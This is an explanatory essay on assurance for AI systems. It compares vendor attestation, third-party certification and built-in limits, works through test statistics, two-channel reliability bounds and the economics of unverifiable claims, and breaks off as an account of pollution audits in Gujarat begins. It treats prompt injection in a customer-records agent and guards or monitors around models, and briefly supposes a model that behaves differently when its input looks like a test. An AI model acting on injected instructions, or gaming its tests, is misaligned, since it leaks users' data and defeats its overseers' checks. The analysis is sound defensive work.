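# Attestation and construction as sources of assurance for AI systems

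## Promises, certificates and design as grounds for trusting a system

Attestation and construction are two sources of assurance, which is justified confidence that a stated claim about a system is true. An attestation is a statement by some party that a system or process meets stated requirements. Construction means making a system so that a property follows from its design, under stated assumptions. A hospital that buys an infusion pump usually has some assurance from both. The manufacturer and perhaps a testing body attest that the pump meets requirements, and a clamp in the pump stops the drug from flowing freely when a nurse removes the tubing. A company that buys an AI system is in a similar position, except that nobody yet knows how to build much of the behaviour people want into an AI model.

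### Claims, evidence and specifications

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE publish a joint vocabulary, *Systems and software engineering* (2025). It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Assurance therefore applies to a particular claim about a product, not to the product as such. A claim must be a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within certain limits, for a certain period and under stated conditions, with limits on the uncertainty as well. "Our software is secure" does not meet this definition, but "Version 4 of this program, on this network, will accept no login without a password before the end of next year" comes close.

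Evidence is the data that an argument uses to support a claim, such as the results of tests, inspections, simulations or audits. The argument matters as much as the data. For example, a year of accident-free driving in Arizona is evidence about driving on winter roads in Norway only if somebody can explain why the two are alike.

A safety case is a structured document that sets out claims, argument and evidence to show that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Assurance case is the wider term, for claims of any kind. ISO/IEC/IEEE ask for a logically sound argument, meaning that the premises are all true and the conclusion follows from them. Hardly any real case can meet that standard with certainty, since some of its premises concern the future. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the US Department of Defense and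 the non-profit research organisation MITRE, sets a more modest top claim, that the system will achieve its purpose within its defined scope "without introducing unacceptable risks". Someone must then define the scope and decide which risks are acceptable, and a buyer may well disagree with the vendor about both.

A claim is also no better than its specification, the exact statement of the property the system is supposed to have. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish the specification, which describes how the system itself must behave, from the requirement, which describes the change people want it to make in the world. In their account of classical safety engineering, engineers first ask whether a system that met the requirements would be safe in its environment. They then verify that the specification captures the requirements,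 that the implementation matches the specification, and that anything extra in the implementation, such as unused functions in a software library, does no harm. A program can match its specification and still hurt someone if the requirements rested on false assumptions about the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby regard these assumptions as often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the work.

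### Attestation and who makes it

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000:2020) distinguishes between a promise, a certificate and a test report, which are blurred in everyday speech. Someone first establishes facts about a product by testing, inspection or audit. Someone then reviews the findings and decides whether they show that the product meets the requirements. Attestation is the next step, the issue of a statement that "fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". The statement conveys the conclusion to people who did not see the work behind it. A note to the definition says that the statement does not by itself create a contractual or legal guarantee.

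ISO/IEC then sort attestations by who issues them. A declaration comes from the first party, the person or organisation that provides the product. Certification comes from a third party, who is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. Customers can also attest, as second parties, though the standard has no special term for this. If an outside consultant works on the provider's behalf and under its control, the activity still counts as first-party, and the result is a declaration rather than a certificate.

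Self-attestation is a vendor's attestation about its own product or practice. Many people call it "self-certification", but the IEC deprecates that term in its online dictionary entry *first-party attestation* because readers may think a certification body did the work.

An authoritative body usually vouches for a certifier through accreditation, an attestation that the certifier is competent and impartial. Because products change, certifiers can repeat their checks and suspend or withdraw a certificate that no longer holds. Every attestation has a scope, the range of objects and characteristics it covers, and a reader who skips the scope can easily assume that the attestation covers more than it does.

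### Construction and inherently safer design

When someone opens the door of a microwave oven, the latch works a switch that cuts the current to the part that produces the microwaves. The microwaves therefore cannot burn a hand that reaches in, whatever the timer or control software is doing. Engineers call such a device a hardware interlock. It relies on two easily stated assumptions, that the switch contacts have not welded shut and that nobody has bridged them.

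Software can also prevent some errors by design. In a memory-safe programming language, the compiler and run-time checks block any access to memory that the program does not legitimately hold. Even a careless programmer cannot introduce such errors, provided that the compiler is correct and the programmer avoids the sections where the language permits unchecked access.

Avoiding a hazard is even better than guarding against it. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz complained that designers usually identify a hazard and then add equipment to control it, when a different design might have avoided it. He summed up the principle as "what you don't have, can't leak". His best-known case is Bhopal in India, where a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people in 1984. The plant made the substance on the way to its final product, and storing it was convenient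 but not essential. If the plant had used it up as it was made, a broken pipe could have released only a few kilograms, whereas the storage tank held about a hundred tons, according to Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*. Even if those figures are inexact, a leak can't exceed the amount on site.

He called the approach inherently safer design. Designers can use less of a hazardous material, replace it with a safer one, keep it in a less hazardous form, or drop the operation that needs it. One of his examples is a waterworks that controls the acidity of drinking water with carbon dioxide instead of sulphuric acid. An operator who injects too much does no harm, because the excess gas doesn't dissolve.

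Kletz's remarks on fire protection are useful well outside chemistry. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and even then the valves may not open. Fire insulation is passive, so it doesn't have to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and not put it back. Using a material that does not burn removes the possibility of fire. The microwave's door switch is likewise a good protective device that can still break, while a plant that avoids a hazard by never holding the dangerous stock does not depend on a device working.

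He called his suggestions "aims, not panaceas". Safer designs bring hazards of their own, such as the extra moving parts in a compact rotating distillation unit that he favoured. Some products are also useful because of the property that makes them hazardous, as petrol is useful because it burns.

### An AI agent with access to customer records

Suppose a company wants an AI agent with access to its customer database to help staff with bills and complaints. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses and carries out a series of actions by calling software tools, such as a database search or an e-mail client. The company requires that the agent not send customer records outside the company. The agent could do so by accidentally attaching the wrong file, or through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model acts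 on them when the agent reads it.

The specification must be precise before anyone can promise to meet it. The company has to decide whether a summary of a record counts as a record, whether "outside" includes the vendor's servers, where the model may be running, and whether a web request counts as a message if its address contains an account number. Suppose the company answers yes to all three. The agent must then send nothing derived from a customer record to any machine that the company does not control. Three vendors now make offers.

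One vendor simply states that its agent will not do this. For the claim to hold, the vendor must know how the agent behaves in surroundings like the buyer's, report this honestly, mean the same by "record" and "outside" as the buyer does, and keep the statement true through every update. Hardly anyone except the vendor can check these things. The buyer can read its own logs, but a log shows a leak only after it has happened, and only on channels that someone thought to log. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, is meant to change this situation. It argues that those who release AI systems should have to prove that the systems perform as claimed. The vendor's statement still has some value, because the vendor may know more about the agent than anybody else does, and the buyer can hold the vendor to a written statement.

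Another vendor has a certificate. An auditor tested the agent, in some tests with hidden instructions, and no records leaked. ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which concerns events that have already occurred or results already obtained, from validation, which concerns an intended future use and confirms only that the claim is plausible. The auditor has verified that the agent did not leak records in the tests, but the buyer wants to know whether it will leak them at work. The results support that prediction only if the tests resemble the real use and the real attacks, the tested agent is the one on sale, with the same model version and tools, and the auditor is competent and willing to fail a paying client. The auditor can check the results, while the buyer can check the auditor's standing and the certificate's scope and, if the report describes the tests in enough detail, repeat a few of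 them.

One certificate of roughly this kind is AIUC-1, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched for AI agents in 2025. It has more than 50 controls, including safeguards against data leakage, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser treats an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence but sees problems with how the scheme works. The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agent to certify and who audits it. AIUC writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Its founders answer that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC bears the loss when a certified agent causes one. Zeltser thinks it will take several cycles of scrutiny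 to find out what the certificate is worth. In the meantime, he advises buyers to ask exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to see the latest quarterly retest.

The last vendor offers a deployment with no outbound channel. The model runs on the company's own machines. The agent has no e-mail tool or browser, and its network link reaches only the customer database and the staff's screens. Even if the model misreads a request or an attacker controls every word it produces, the records stay inside. This holds only if the list of channels is complete (a shared folder that copies itself to a cloud service would be a channel), the network equipment works as configured, and nobody later adds an outside connection. The company's own network engineers can check all of this without having to judge the model, by tracing the cables, reading the configuration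 and trying to send something out.

They establish less than they may seem to. A clerk can still copy an answer from the screen into a private e-mail. The agent can also no longer write to customers, which may have been why the company bought it, so the company is in the same position as the petrol refiner. Kletz's slogan suggests first asking whether the agent needs the records at all, since an agent that sees only billing totals without names has very little to leak.

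### Trained behaviour and built-in limits

The vendor's promise and the auditor's certificate both concern trained behaviour, meaning what a model tends to do because of its training, with no mechanism to prevent it from doing otherwise. Training adjusts the model's numerical weights, often billions of them, until its outputs on the training examples are good. A developer can train a model to decline requests to forward customer data, and it may decline nearly every time. But the e-mail tool is still there, and the model can still produce the text that calls it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the hope that a system that works on the training examples will work on all similar ones. Engineers cannot spell out and verify the reasons for its behaviour as they can for a conventional design. Kapusta and colleagues add that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and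 that typically no formal theory guarantees what a model will do.

A built-in limit is a restriction that something outside the model enforces, such as a missing permission, a hardware interlock or a cut network link. It holds whatever the model outputs, so the argument for it doesn't depend on the model's weights. Bloomfield and Rushby favour designs in which simple, conventionally engineered "guards" surround the AI and the safety argument assumes little or nothing about the AI. They contrast this with seeking assurance in the AI component directly, but they acknowledge that the distinction blurs because guards often need AI to do their work, as when the guard on a self-driving car has to perceive other cars.

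The same difficulty arises as soon as the company gives the customer-records agent e-mail again. The company could build in a limit by using a filter to block all outside addresses. But a filter that allows outside mail unless it contains a customer record has to recognise the record, even if it is paraphrased, and probably needs its own model to do so. The company is then relying on trained behaviour again, now in two models. That may well be safer than relying on one if the two tend to fail on different occasions, but no mechanism rules out a leak.

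Trained behaviour is not inferior to constraints built into hardware, since hardware cannot enforce properties such as courtesy or sound medical advice. Training is the main tool developers have for these properties, and outsiders depend on somebody to examine the results and report them truthfully.

Testing supports both kinds of assurance, but a good result justifies a broader conclusion when the system's design explains it. When a network engineer tests a firewall by sending a message to an outside address and it fails to arrive, she already has an explanation (no route exists), and the test checks that explanation against the real equipment. When an auditor feeds an agent a thousand malicious documents and no record gets out, the auditor has no comparable explanation, so the result may not hold for the next document. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that aircraft regulators demand more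 reliability than any feasible amount of testing can establish, so engineers begin with reasons drawn from the design and use tests to strengthen that case.

### A reason why, and a reason to believe

Construction makes a property hold, while attestation gives an outsider reason to believe that it holds. A system can have either without the other. A vendor may truthfully state that its agent has never leaked a record, even though nothing in the design prevents a leak. An agent may also run in perfect isolation in a data centre without customers having any way to know that it does.

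A sound design gives more assurance to people who can inspect it than to people who must rely on the vendor's word. Suppose the company with the isolated agent relaxes its specification, accepts the vendor's servers as "inside", and lets the vendor host the agent. The vendor reports that the servers have no outbound channel. The isolation may be real, and if so it protects the records as well as it did on the company's premises. But the company's engineers cannot trace the cables, so they must weigh the report as they would any self-attestation, by asking whether the vendor knows, whether it is honest and whether anything has changed since. For a buyer who cannot inspect the construction, it is therefore a promise. It is arguably a better promise than most, since a vendor can be surer that a cable is missing than that a model will behave, but the buyer benefits from this only as far as it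 believes the vendor.

A third party can examine the design on the buyer's behalf. The testing company UL Solutions offers a mark for the privacy of AI models on personal computers. Its assessors verify that the system matches its documentation, that it has no undocumented modules related to data privacy, and that confidential data used by the models "never leaves the PC or is protected by appropriate security measures". The mark certifies the system's construction, at least in part, and the buyer relies on both the design and the assessor. Because of the word "or", a computer that sends well-protected data to a server could apparently qualify, as could one that sends nothing. There is also a technical method, remote attestation, in which a chip signs a message that identifies the software it is running.

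Even a buyer who inspects a system in person must take some things on trust. A network engineer, for example, trusts the switch maker's account of how the switch works, and the switch maker relies on its chip supplier. Construction reduces the number of things a buyer must take on trust. If the designer has chosen well, those that remain are mostly ordinary components that many other customers also have reason to check.

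## What theory says about testing and about promises

When an auditor feeds the customer-records agent a thousand malicious documents and no record gets out, the result supports a weaker claim than most buyers would guess, and we can calculate how weak with elementary probability. A vendor's promise raises the further question of whether the vendor has any reason to tell the truth, which economists have studied extensively.

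### How many clean tests a claim needs

Assume that the agent leaks with the same probability p on every document, and that one result has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one document without a leak is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean documents in a row is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants to claim "at most p" must run enough tests that an agent as bad as p would probably have failed at least one. For a confidence level c, the chance of a clean run from such an agent may be no more than 1 − c. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free tests:

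n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that an agent leaks at most once per thousand documents takes 2,995 tests with no leaks. If the auditor's thousand documents produce no leaks, they support only a limit of about three leaks per thousand. An agent that leaked at that rate and read 500 documents a day would leak more than once a day on average.

The 95% means that an agent with a leak rate of p or worse would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. If fifty vendors with such agents take the test, up to two or three would pass on average. The 95% is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on how believable the claim was before the test.

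Raising confidence from 95% to 99% that a system's failure rate is below one in a thousand increases the number of failure-free tests needed from 2,995 to 4,603. Showing that failures are rarer takes far more testing. At 95% confidence, a claim of less than one failure in a million tests needs about 3 million failure-free tests, and a claim of less than one failure in a billion hours needs about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 342,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still need 342 years.

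The billion hours come from civil aviation, where regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure in that time. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

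Bloomfield and Rushby give a shorter time for the same target, about 115,000 years, because they count only the billion hours. After n hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another n hours without one is about even. By the formula above, a billion hours without a failure would give 63% confidence.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, looked for a way to avoid such long tests and found none. They worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and had flight software in mind. For a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years on average to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies would shorten the average wait to 114 years, but fault-tolerant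 systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to try a shortcut: fix each bug as it turns up, plot how fast the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to turn up.

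Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows so much. Bugs that cause frequent failures turn up early and programmers remove them. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so removing one improves the program very little. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and let the results outvote a wrong one. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will hardly ever fail together. But suppose that they do fail together once in 100,000 hours, because some inputs are hard for everybody. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure at all. Butler and Finelli calculate that engineers who then assumed independence would put the system's failure rate at about 3 in 100 million per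 hour, when the real figure was no better than one in 100,000. (An experiment with 27 versions of one program tested independence directly, and the next section describes it.)

They concluded that engineers must either settle for a reliability that tests can measure or give up measuring it by experiment, and they found neither option appealing. Littlewood and Strigini largely agreed. They found that combining test results with knowledge of the system's structure and of good engineering practice raises the level of reliability that one can validate, but not by enough, and they saw no solution for systems that rely on complex software.

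In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their earlier argument and thought it still held, although cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. They objected to readers who had turned it into a universal limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How strong a claim can be depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

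Butler and Finelli's own figures support this. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can give it ten a second, it would reach the aviation target after little more than a year of testing. They set such systems aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. An AI agent that reads office mail is probably closer to the slow system than to an autopilot. Testers can feed documents to many copies of it at once, so a test of three million documents would be large but not unreasonable.

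Regulators do approve aircraft software, and its safety record is good. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute this to what engineers know before testing starts. If assessors are already 95% confident, from the design and its verification, that the software contains no dangerous fault, then n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Approval can also come in stages. A new aircraft type may need confidence for only 100,000 hours in its first year, when few are flying, so 10,000 hours of testing are enough. Experience from that year then supports confidence in the next. This reasoning depends on the initial 95% confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that assessors may not be able to reach it for AI components, because nobody can verify their design in this way.

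### Attackers, updates and unnoticed failures

The formula assumes that the test documents are a fair sample of the documents the agent will process at work. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing the wording of some of those documents. Suppose that one document in a billion contains a wording that makes the agent leak. A test of three million random documents has a 0.3% chance of including one, so the auditor will almost certainly report a clean run and a leak rate below one in a million, which is true. But an attacker can try different wordings until one works and then reuse it, and on documents with that wording the probability of a leak is close to one.

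Random testing estimates how often failures occur among documents of a certain kind. It can't show that no dangerous document exists, which is what a buyer with enemies needs to know. Hiring attackers is much better than drawing documents at random, but the result then depends on how skilled and patient those attackers were, and the formula doesn't account for more skilled ones. A language model whose behaviour depends on whether its input looks like a test causes a similar problem, even without an attacker.

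Updates break a different assumption, that the system on sale is the one the auditor tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much less reliable it can make the program. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time without trouble. A vendor that retrains its model every month is in a worse position, since training changes numbers throughout the model and nobody can point to the lines that changed. Three million clean tests of the June model are weak evidence about the July model unless there is reason to think the two behave alike. Updating the model does not, however, undo a physical restriction such as a cut network cable.

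Testing also depends on detecting failures when they occur. Software testers call whatever decides whether an output was correct an oracle. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article says that doubts about the oracle and the test equipment limit testing, and that this limit matters more once tests are inexpensive to run. If the leak detector in the auditor's test recognises only exact copies, an agent could leak a paraphrased record in each of three million tests and still pass.

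### A complex channel and a simple one

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. One is software with about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the software was required to fail on no more than one in 1,000 occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The other is hard-wired and far simpler, and someone might reasonably claim that its design has no faults.

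Multiplying the failure probabilities of two complex systems is the wrong way to estimate how often both fail. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000, so multiplication predicts a joint failure once in a million demands. But they fail together on a hundredth of the hard demands, or once in 10,000 demands overall. The prediction is too low by a factor of 100, even though neither system influences the other.

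Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found that multiplication is legitimate after all if one asks how probable it is that the simple system, or "channel", can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They call a channel perfect if its design will never cause a critical failure. Let A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and B the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

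Both channels must fail for the reactor to keep running when it should stop. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. The chance of a joint failure is therefore no greater than the chance that the complex channel fails on this demand and the simple channel is imperfect. Whether the simple channel has a flaw is a fixed fact about it, the same on every demand, so once A and B are known, a flaw in the simple channel tells us nothing about whether the complex channel will fail this time. The probabilities multiply:

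P(both fail on a demand) ≤ A × B

The bound is cautious because it assumes that a flawed simple channel fails every time the complex one does. With A = 1 in 10,000 and B = 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in a million. Establishing that figure by testing the whole system would take about 3 million demands without a failure. Testing the complex channel to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000, and the argument for the simple channel provides the remaining factor of 100.

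A value of 1 in 100 for B means that if engineers designed and checked a hundred such simple channels equally well, about one would contain a flaw. It does not mean that the channel fails on every hundredth demand. Ninety-nine of the resulting systems would never fail in this way, and the other may fail as often as once in 10,000 demands. One in a million is the average over all hundred systems.

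The bound is also useful against an attacker. If the attacker can make the complex channel fail at will, A rises to 1 and the bound becomes B, or one in a hundred. This is far worse than one in a million, but a cleverer attacker can't make it any worse, because a perfect channel handles every demand it could meet, including those an attacker chooses.

### Where B could come from, and what it leaves out

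Nobody can count failures to estimate B, because a single critical failure would prove the channel imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that its owners must then replace it entirely. The evidence must come from an exact specification of the critical property, a formal proof that the program meets it, and tests that find nothing wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple and thoroughly analysed channel. They use 1 in 100 in their example because nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

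They expect the good record of certified aircraft software to support low values of B in time. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting the most relevant data, on how often a property that someone had "proved" later turned out to be false. B is therefore an expert's degree of belief, supported by little data. A value of one in a hundred seems modest for a microwave's door switch but rash for a program of 100,000 lines. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later relaxed the demand for perfection and analysed a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

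A more serious limitation is that both channels can fail for the same reason, such as a fault in a shared sensor or a misunderstanding of what the system should do. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for this, so the bound becomes roughly C + A × B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a plausible and conservative value for C, in line with a limit that British nuclear assessors recommend. In the example above, C is ten times as large as A × B, so improving either channel would hardly change the total of about 1.1 in 100,000.

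Their example is an Airbus A340 that lost power in two of its four engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 and landed safely at Amsterdam. It had plenty of fuel, but in the wrong tanks. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier took charge. That computer could not send any output, so its correct commands never reached the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The designers had built the same wrong idea of a healthy computer into both the fuel control system and the warning system meant to protect it.

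Even when everything works, adding a second way to shut down a reactor also adds a second way to shut it down by mistake. Littlewood and Rushby include such false alarms in their calculation of the overall risk. In the customer-records example, the equivalent is a filter that stops a clerk from sending a harmless letter.

### An AI model in the complex channel

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this reasoning to AI, with the model as the complex channel and one of their conventionally engineered guards as the simple one. They think very strong claims about the whole system are justified, whatever the model does, if the guard uses no AI and assessors can consider it possibly perfect. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. A conventional navigation system checks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it is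 about to leave, so nobody has to understand how the AI flies.

The argument fails when the guard itself needs AI, as on a self-driving car. A trained image recogniser is bound to misclassify some image, so its B is effectively 1, and the bound A × B is no better than A alone. The guard may still prevent many accidents, but the bound does not reflect this. Engineers again have two complex channels that may be prone to fail in the same situations. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to expect that two AI systems, each failing once in 10,000 demands, will fail together only once in 100 million. They doubt that any training set contained a scene like the one in San Francisco where another car threw a pedestrian under the wheels of a self-driving Cruise car.

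They still see a use for a guard that uses AI, as a layer between the main system and a crude but dependable guard. A car that slams on the brakes at every cardboard box is safe enough, but hardly anyone would ride in it, and a more perceptive middle layer makes such interventions rare. The safety claim still rests on the crude guard. Alternatively, designers can change the task, for example by giving a shuttle bus its own track so that it does not need to recognise cyclists.

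A general-purpose language model is harder to guard than either vehicle, because what counts as harm depends on what people use it for. Someone who asks for help rewriting a text may be improving their English or hiding plagiarism, and a guard can't distinguish the two from the text alone. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want developers to leave places in their systems where people building a particular application can attach their own guards.

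For the customer-records agent, the missing network route is like the limit on airspace, and the filter that looks for customer data is like the car's camera. Most runtime monitors for language models (described in a later section) are also models and are like the camera. The A × B bound therefore has fairly few uses in AI at present. It helps most where the harm requires a physical or digital action that a simple device can recognise and block.

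### Claims that buyers cannot check

In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) asks what regulators, insurers and users should make of the fact that costly analyses supporting safety approvals are "so often wrong". He adds that this is not about human wickedness. All the doubts about testing would remain even if everyone involved were honest. But vendors and auditors have money at stake, and outsiders have to allow for that when reading their statements.

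In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof used the second-hand car market, where a lemon is a bad car, to describe what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose a careful vendor spends $80,000 on each AI agent it delivers, and the agent is worth $100,000 to a buyer. A careless vendor spends $30,000 on an agent worth $40,000. Half the vendors are careful, but buyers can't tell which half, so they will pay no more than the average value of $70,000. Careful vendors would lose money at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realise that only careless vendors remain and offer at most $40,000. Careful vendors sell nothing, even though a price of $90,000 would have benefited both them and their buyers.

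In Akerlof's model, sellers have no credible way to tell buyers how good their products are. A guarantee can provide one. Suppose vendors offer to pay $1 million for each leak, and buyers will pay $50,000 more for an agent with this guarantee. A careful vendor that expects one leak per hundred customers would pay out an average of $10,000 per customer and gain $40,000. A careless vendor that expects twenty leaks per hundred would pay out $200,000 and lose $150,000. Buyers can therefore treat the offer as evidence that the vendor is careful.

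The guarantee is worthless, though, if customers never find out about the leaks. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Michael Darby and Edi Karni (1973) coined the term "credence qualities" for qualities that a buyer cannot judge even after using the product. Their example is the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, and must take the surgeon's word that the operation was necessary. Economists now call products with such qualities credence goods. Data protection is often one, because a stolen record looks the same as any other.

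Claims about very rare failures are credence goods for a statistical reason too. A customer who uses an agent for 10,000 documents without a leak has learned almost nothing about whether it leaks once in a million documents or once in a billion. The vendor may not know either, whereas the patient could assume that the surgeon had seen the appendix.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) studied what economists call cheap talk, which is statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can check. In their model, an informed sender makes a statement and a receiver then acts on it. How much the receiver can learn depends on how far apart their interests are. Suppose a vendor knows how safe its agent is, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The buyer wants to give the agent access that matches its safety, but the vendor wants the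 agent to get 0.1 more. If the buyer believed exact numbers, a vendor whose agent had a safety of 0.5 would say 0.6. The buyer would expect this and discount the number, and the vendor would exaggerate more.

An exact statement can't be credible here, but a vague one can. With a gap of 0.1, the vendor can credibly say only whether the safety is below or above 0.3. The buyer responds with 0.15 to "below" and 0.65 to "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A vendor with a safety of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two statements. Every other vendor prefers the true one. Once the gap reaches 0.25, no statement carries any information. The same is true when a vendor wants the sale however unsafe its product is and the statement costs it nothing.

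### What a false claim has to cost

A claim is no longer cheap talk when making it falsely can bring a penalty, such as a fine, damages or a lost contract. A vendor that cares only about money will tell the truth if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain from lying.

Suppose a false safety claim would bring a vendor $10 million and the penalty for being caught is $100 million. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $5 million, so lying is profitable. At 20%, the expected penalty is $20 million, which is more than the vendor would gain. The break-even point is 10%, but it rises if the penalty is delayed. At an interest rate of 10%, a penalty ten years away is worth only about $39 million today, so even a 20% chance of being caught would leave lying profitable.

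The formula for clean tests also gives the chance of seeing a leak. Suppose the vendor claims at most one leak in a million documents but knows the real figure is one in 100,000. An auditor has about a 5% chance of seeing a leak in 5,000 tests and about a 20% chance in 22,000. Honesty becomes the better choice for this vendor at around 10,500 tests, far fewer than the 3 million needed to establish the claim. An outsider can therefore have some reason to believe a claim that nobody has tested thoroughly, provided the vendor knows the truth and faces a real test and a heavy penalty. A single leak would not quite prove the claim false, since an honest vendor would have about a 2% chance of seeing one in 22,000 tests. A court or a customer would have to decide whether one leak is strong enough evidence against the vendor.

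A penalty for false claims deters only lies. A vendor that sincerely believes a false number sees no reason to withdraw it, however large the penalty. If the law punishes only vendors that knew their claim was false, it may even encourage vendors not to check. Penalizing false claims regardless of what the vendor knew gives vendors a reason to check, but it will also make some honest vendors reluctant to state a number at all.

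A firm also cannot pay more than it owns. Steven Shavell analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A person or firm is judgment proof if a court can collect little or nothing from them. If the vendor in the example has assets of $30 million, it can lose only $30 million of a $100 million penalty. A 20% chance of detection then has an expected cost of only $6 million, so lying is profitable again. The chance would have to exceed one in three to deter lying. Shavell showed that such firms take too little care, engage too much in risky activities and have too little reason to buy insurance, because part of the loss falls on somebody else. A rich firm is in the same position if the possible harm exceeds its assets.

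Lawmakers can respond by requiring firms to hold a minimum of assets or buy insurance. An insurer then has a reason to be strict, as AIUC's founders argue, and to charge careless firms more. But it has to be able to tell careless firms from careful ones, and it lacks evidence about rare failures, as everyone else does.

### Auditors who want to be hired again

An independent auditor should help, because it can look at things that the buyer can't. But the vendor usually chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor that gives its clients failing results may lose them. This can matter even if no one takes a bribe, because an auditor makes many judgements about which tests to run and whether an odd result counts as a leak, and can give the client the benefit of the doubt each time. The next section describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the way auditors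 are chosen and paid changes.

The usual reply is that a reputation for honesty is an auditor's main asset. Suppose an auditor earns $200,000 a year from one vendor and $10 million from its other clients, and would lose all its clients if it were caught passing an unsafe agent. Passing the agent would then lower the auditor's expected income if the chance of being caught were more than about 2%. If the vendor provided half of the auditor's income, the chance would have to be more than 50%. Reputation is therefore a much stronger safeguard when an auditor has many clients of similar size than when it depends on a handful of AI developers.

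Vendors have reputations to protect as well. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that repeat business can keep a seller honest without courts if customers pay enough above cost that keeping them is worth more to the seller than cheating them once. If customers' trust earns a vendor $3 million a year in profit, that trust is worth about $30 million at an interest rate of 10%. If the vendor would lose all of this on being caught, a false claim that brings in $10 million is unprofitable whenever the chance of detection exceeds one in three, even with no fine.

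Customers still have to discover that a claim was false, and with a credence good they may not. The seller also has to expect to stay in business. If the same vendor sees an even chance each year of going out of business, its $3 million a year is worth only about $2.5 million today, and a false claim that brings in $10 million is profitable even if detection is certain.

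## Experiments on auditors, compilers and redundant programs

Economists had long argued that auditors who depend on their clients will bias their reports in the clients' favor, but this is hard to test because somebody has to repeat the auditor's measurements without the auditor's knowledge. Researchers did this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Computer scientists have similarly tested construction by looking for bugs in programs that come with a mathematical proof and by checking whether programs written separately fail independently.

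### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and report to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The system had safeguards against dishonest auditing. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet everybody involved thought the reports were unreliable. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

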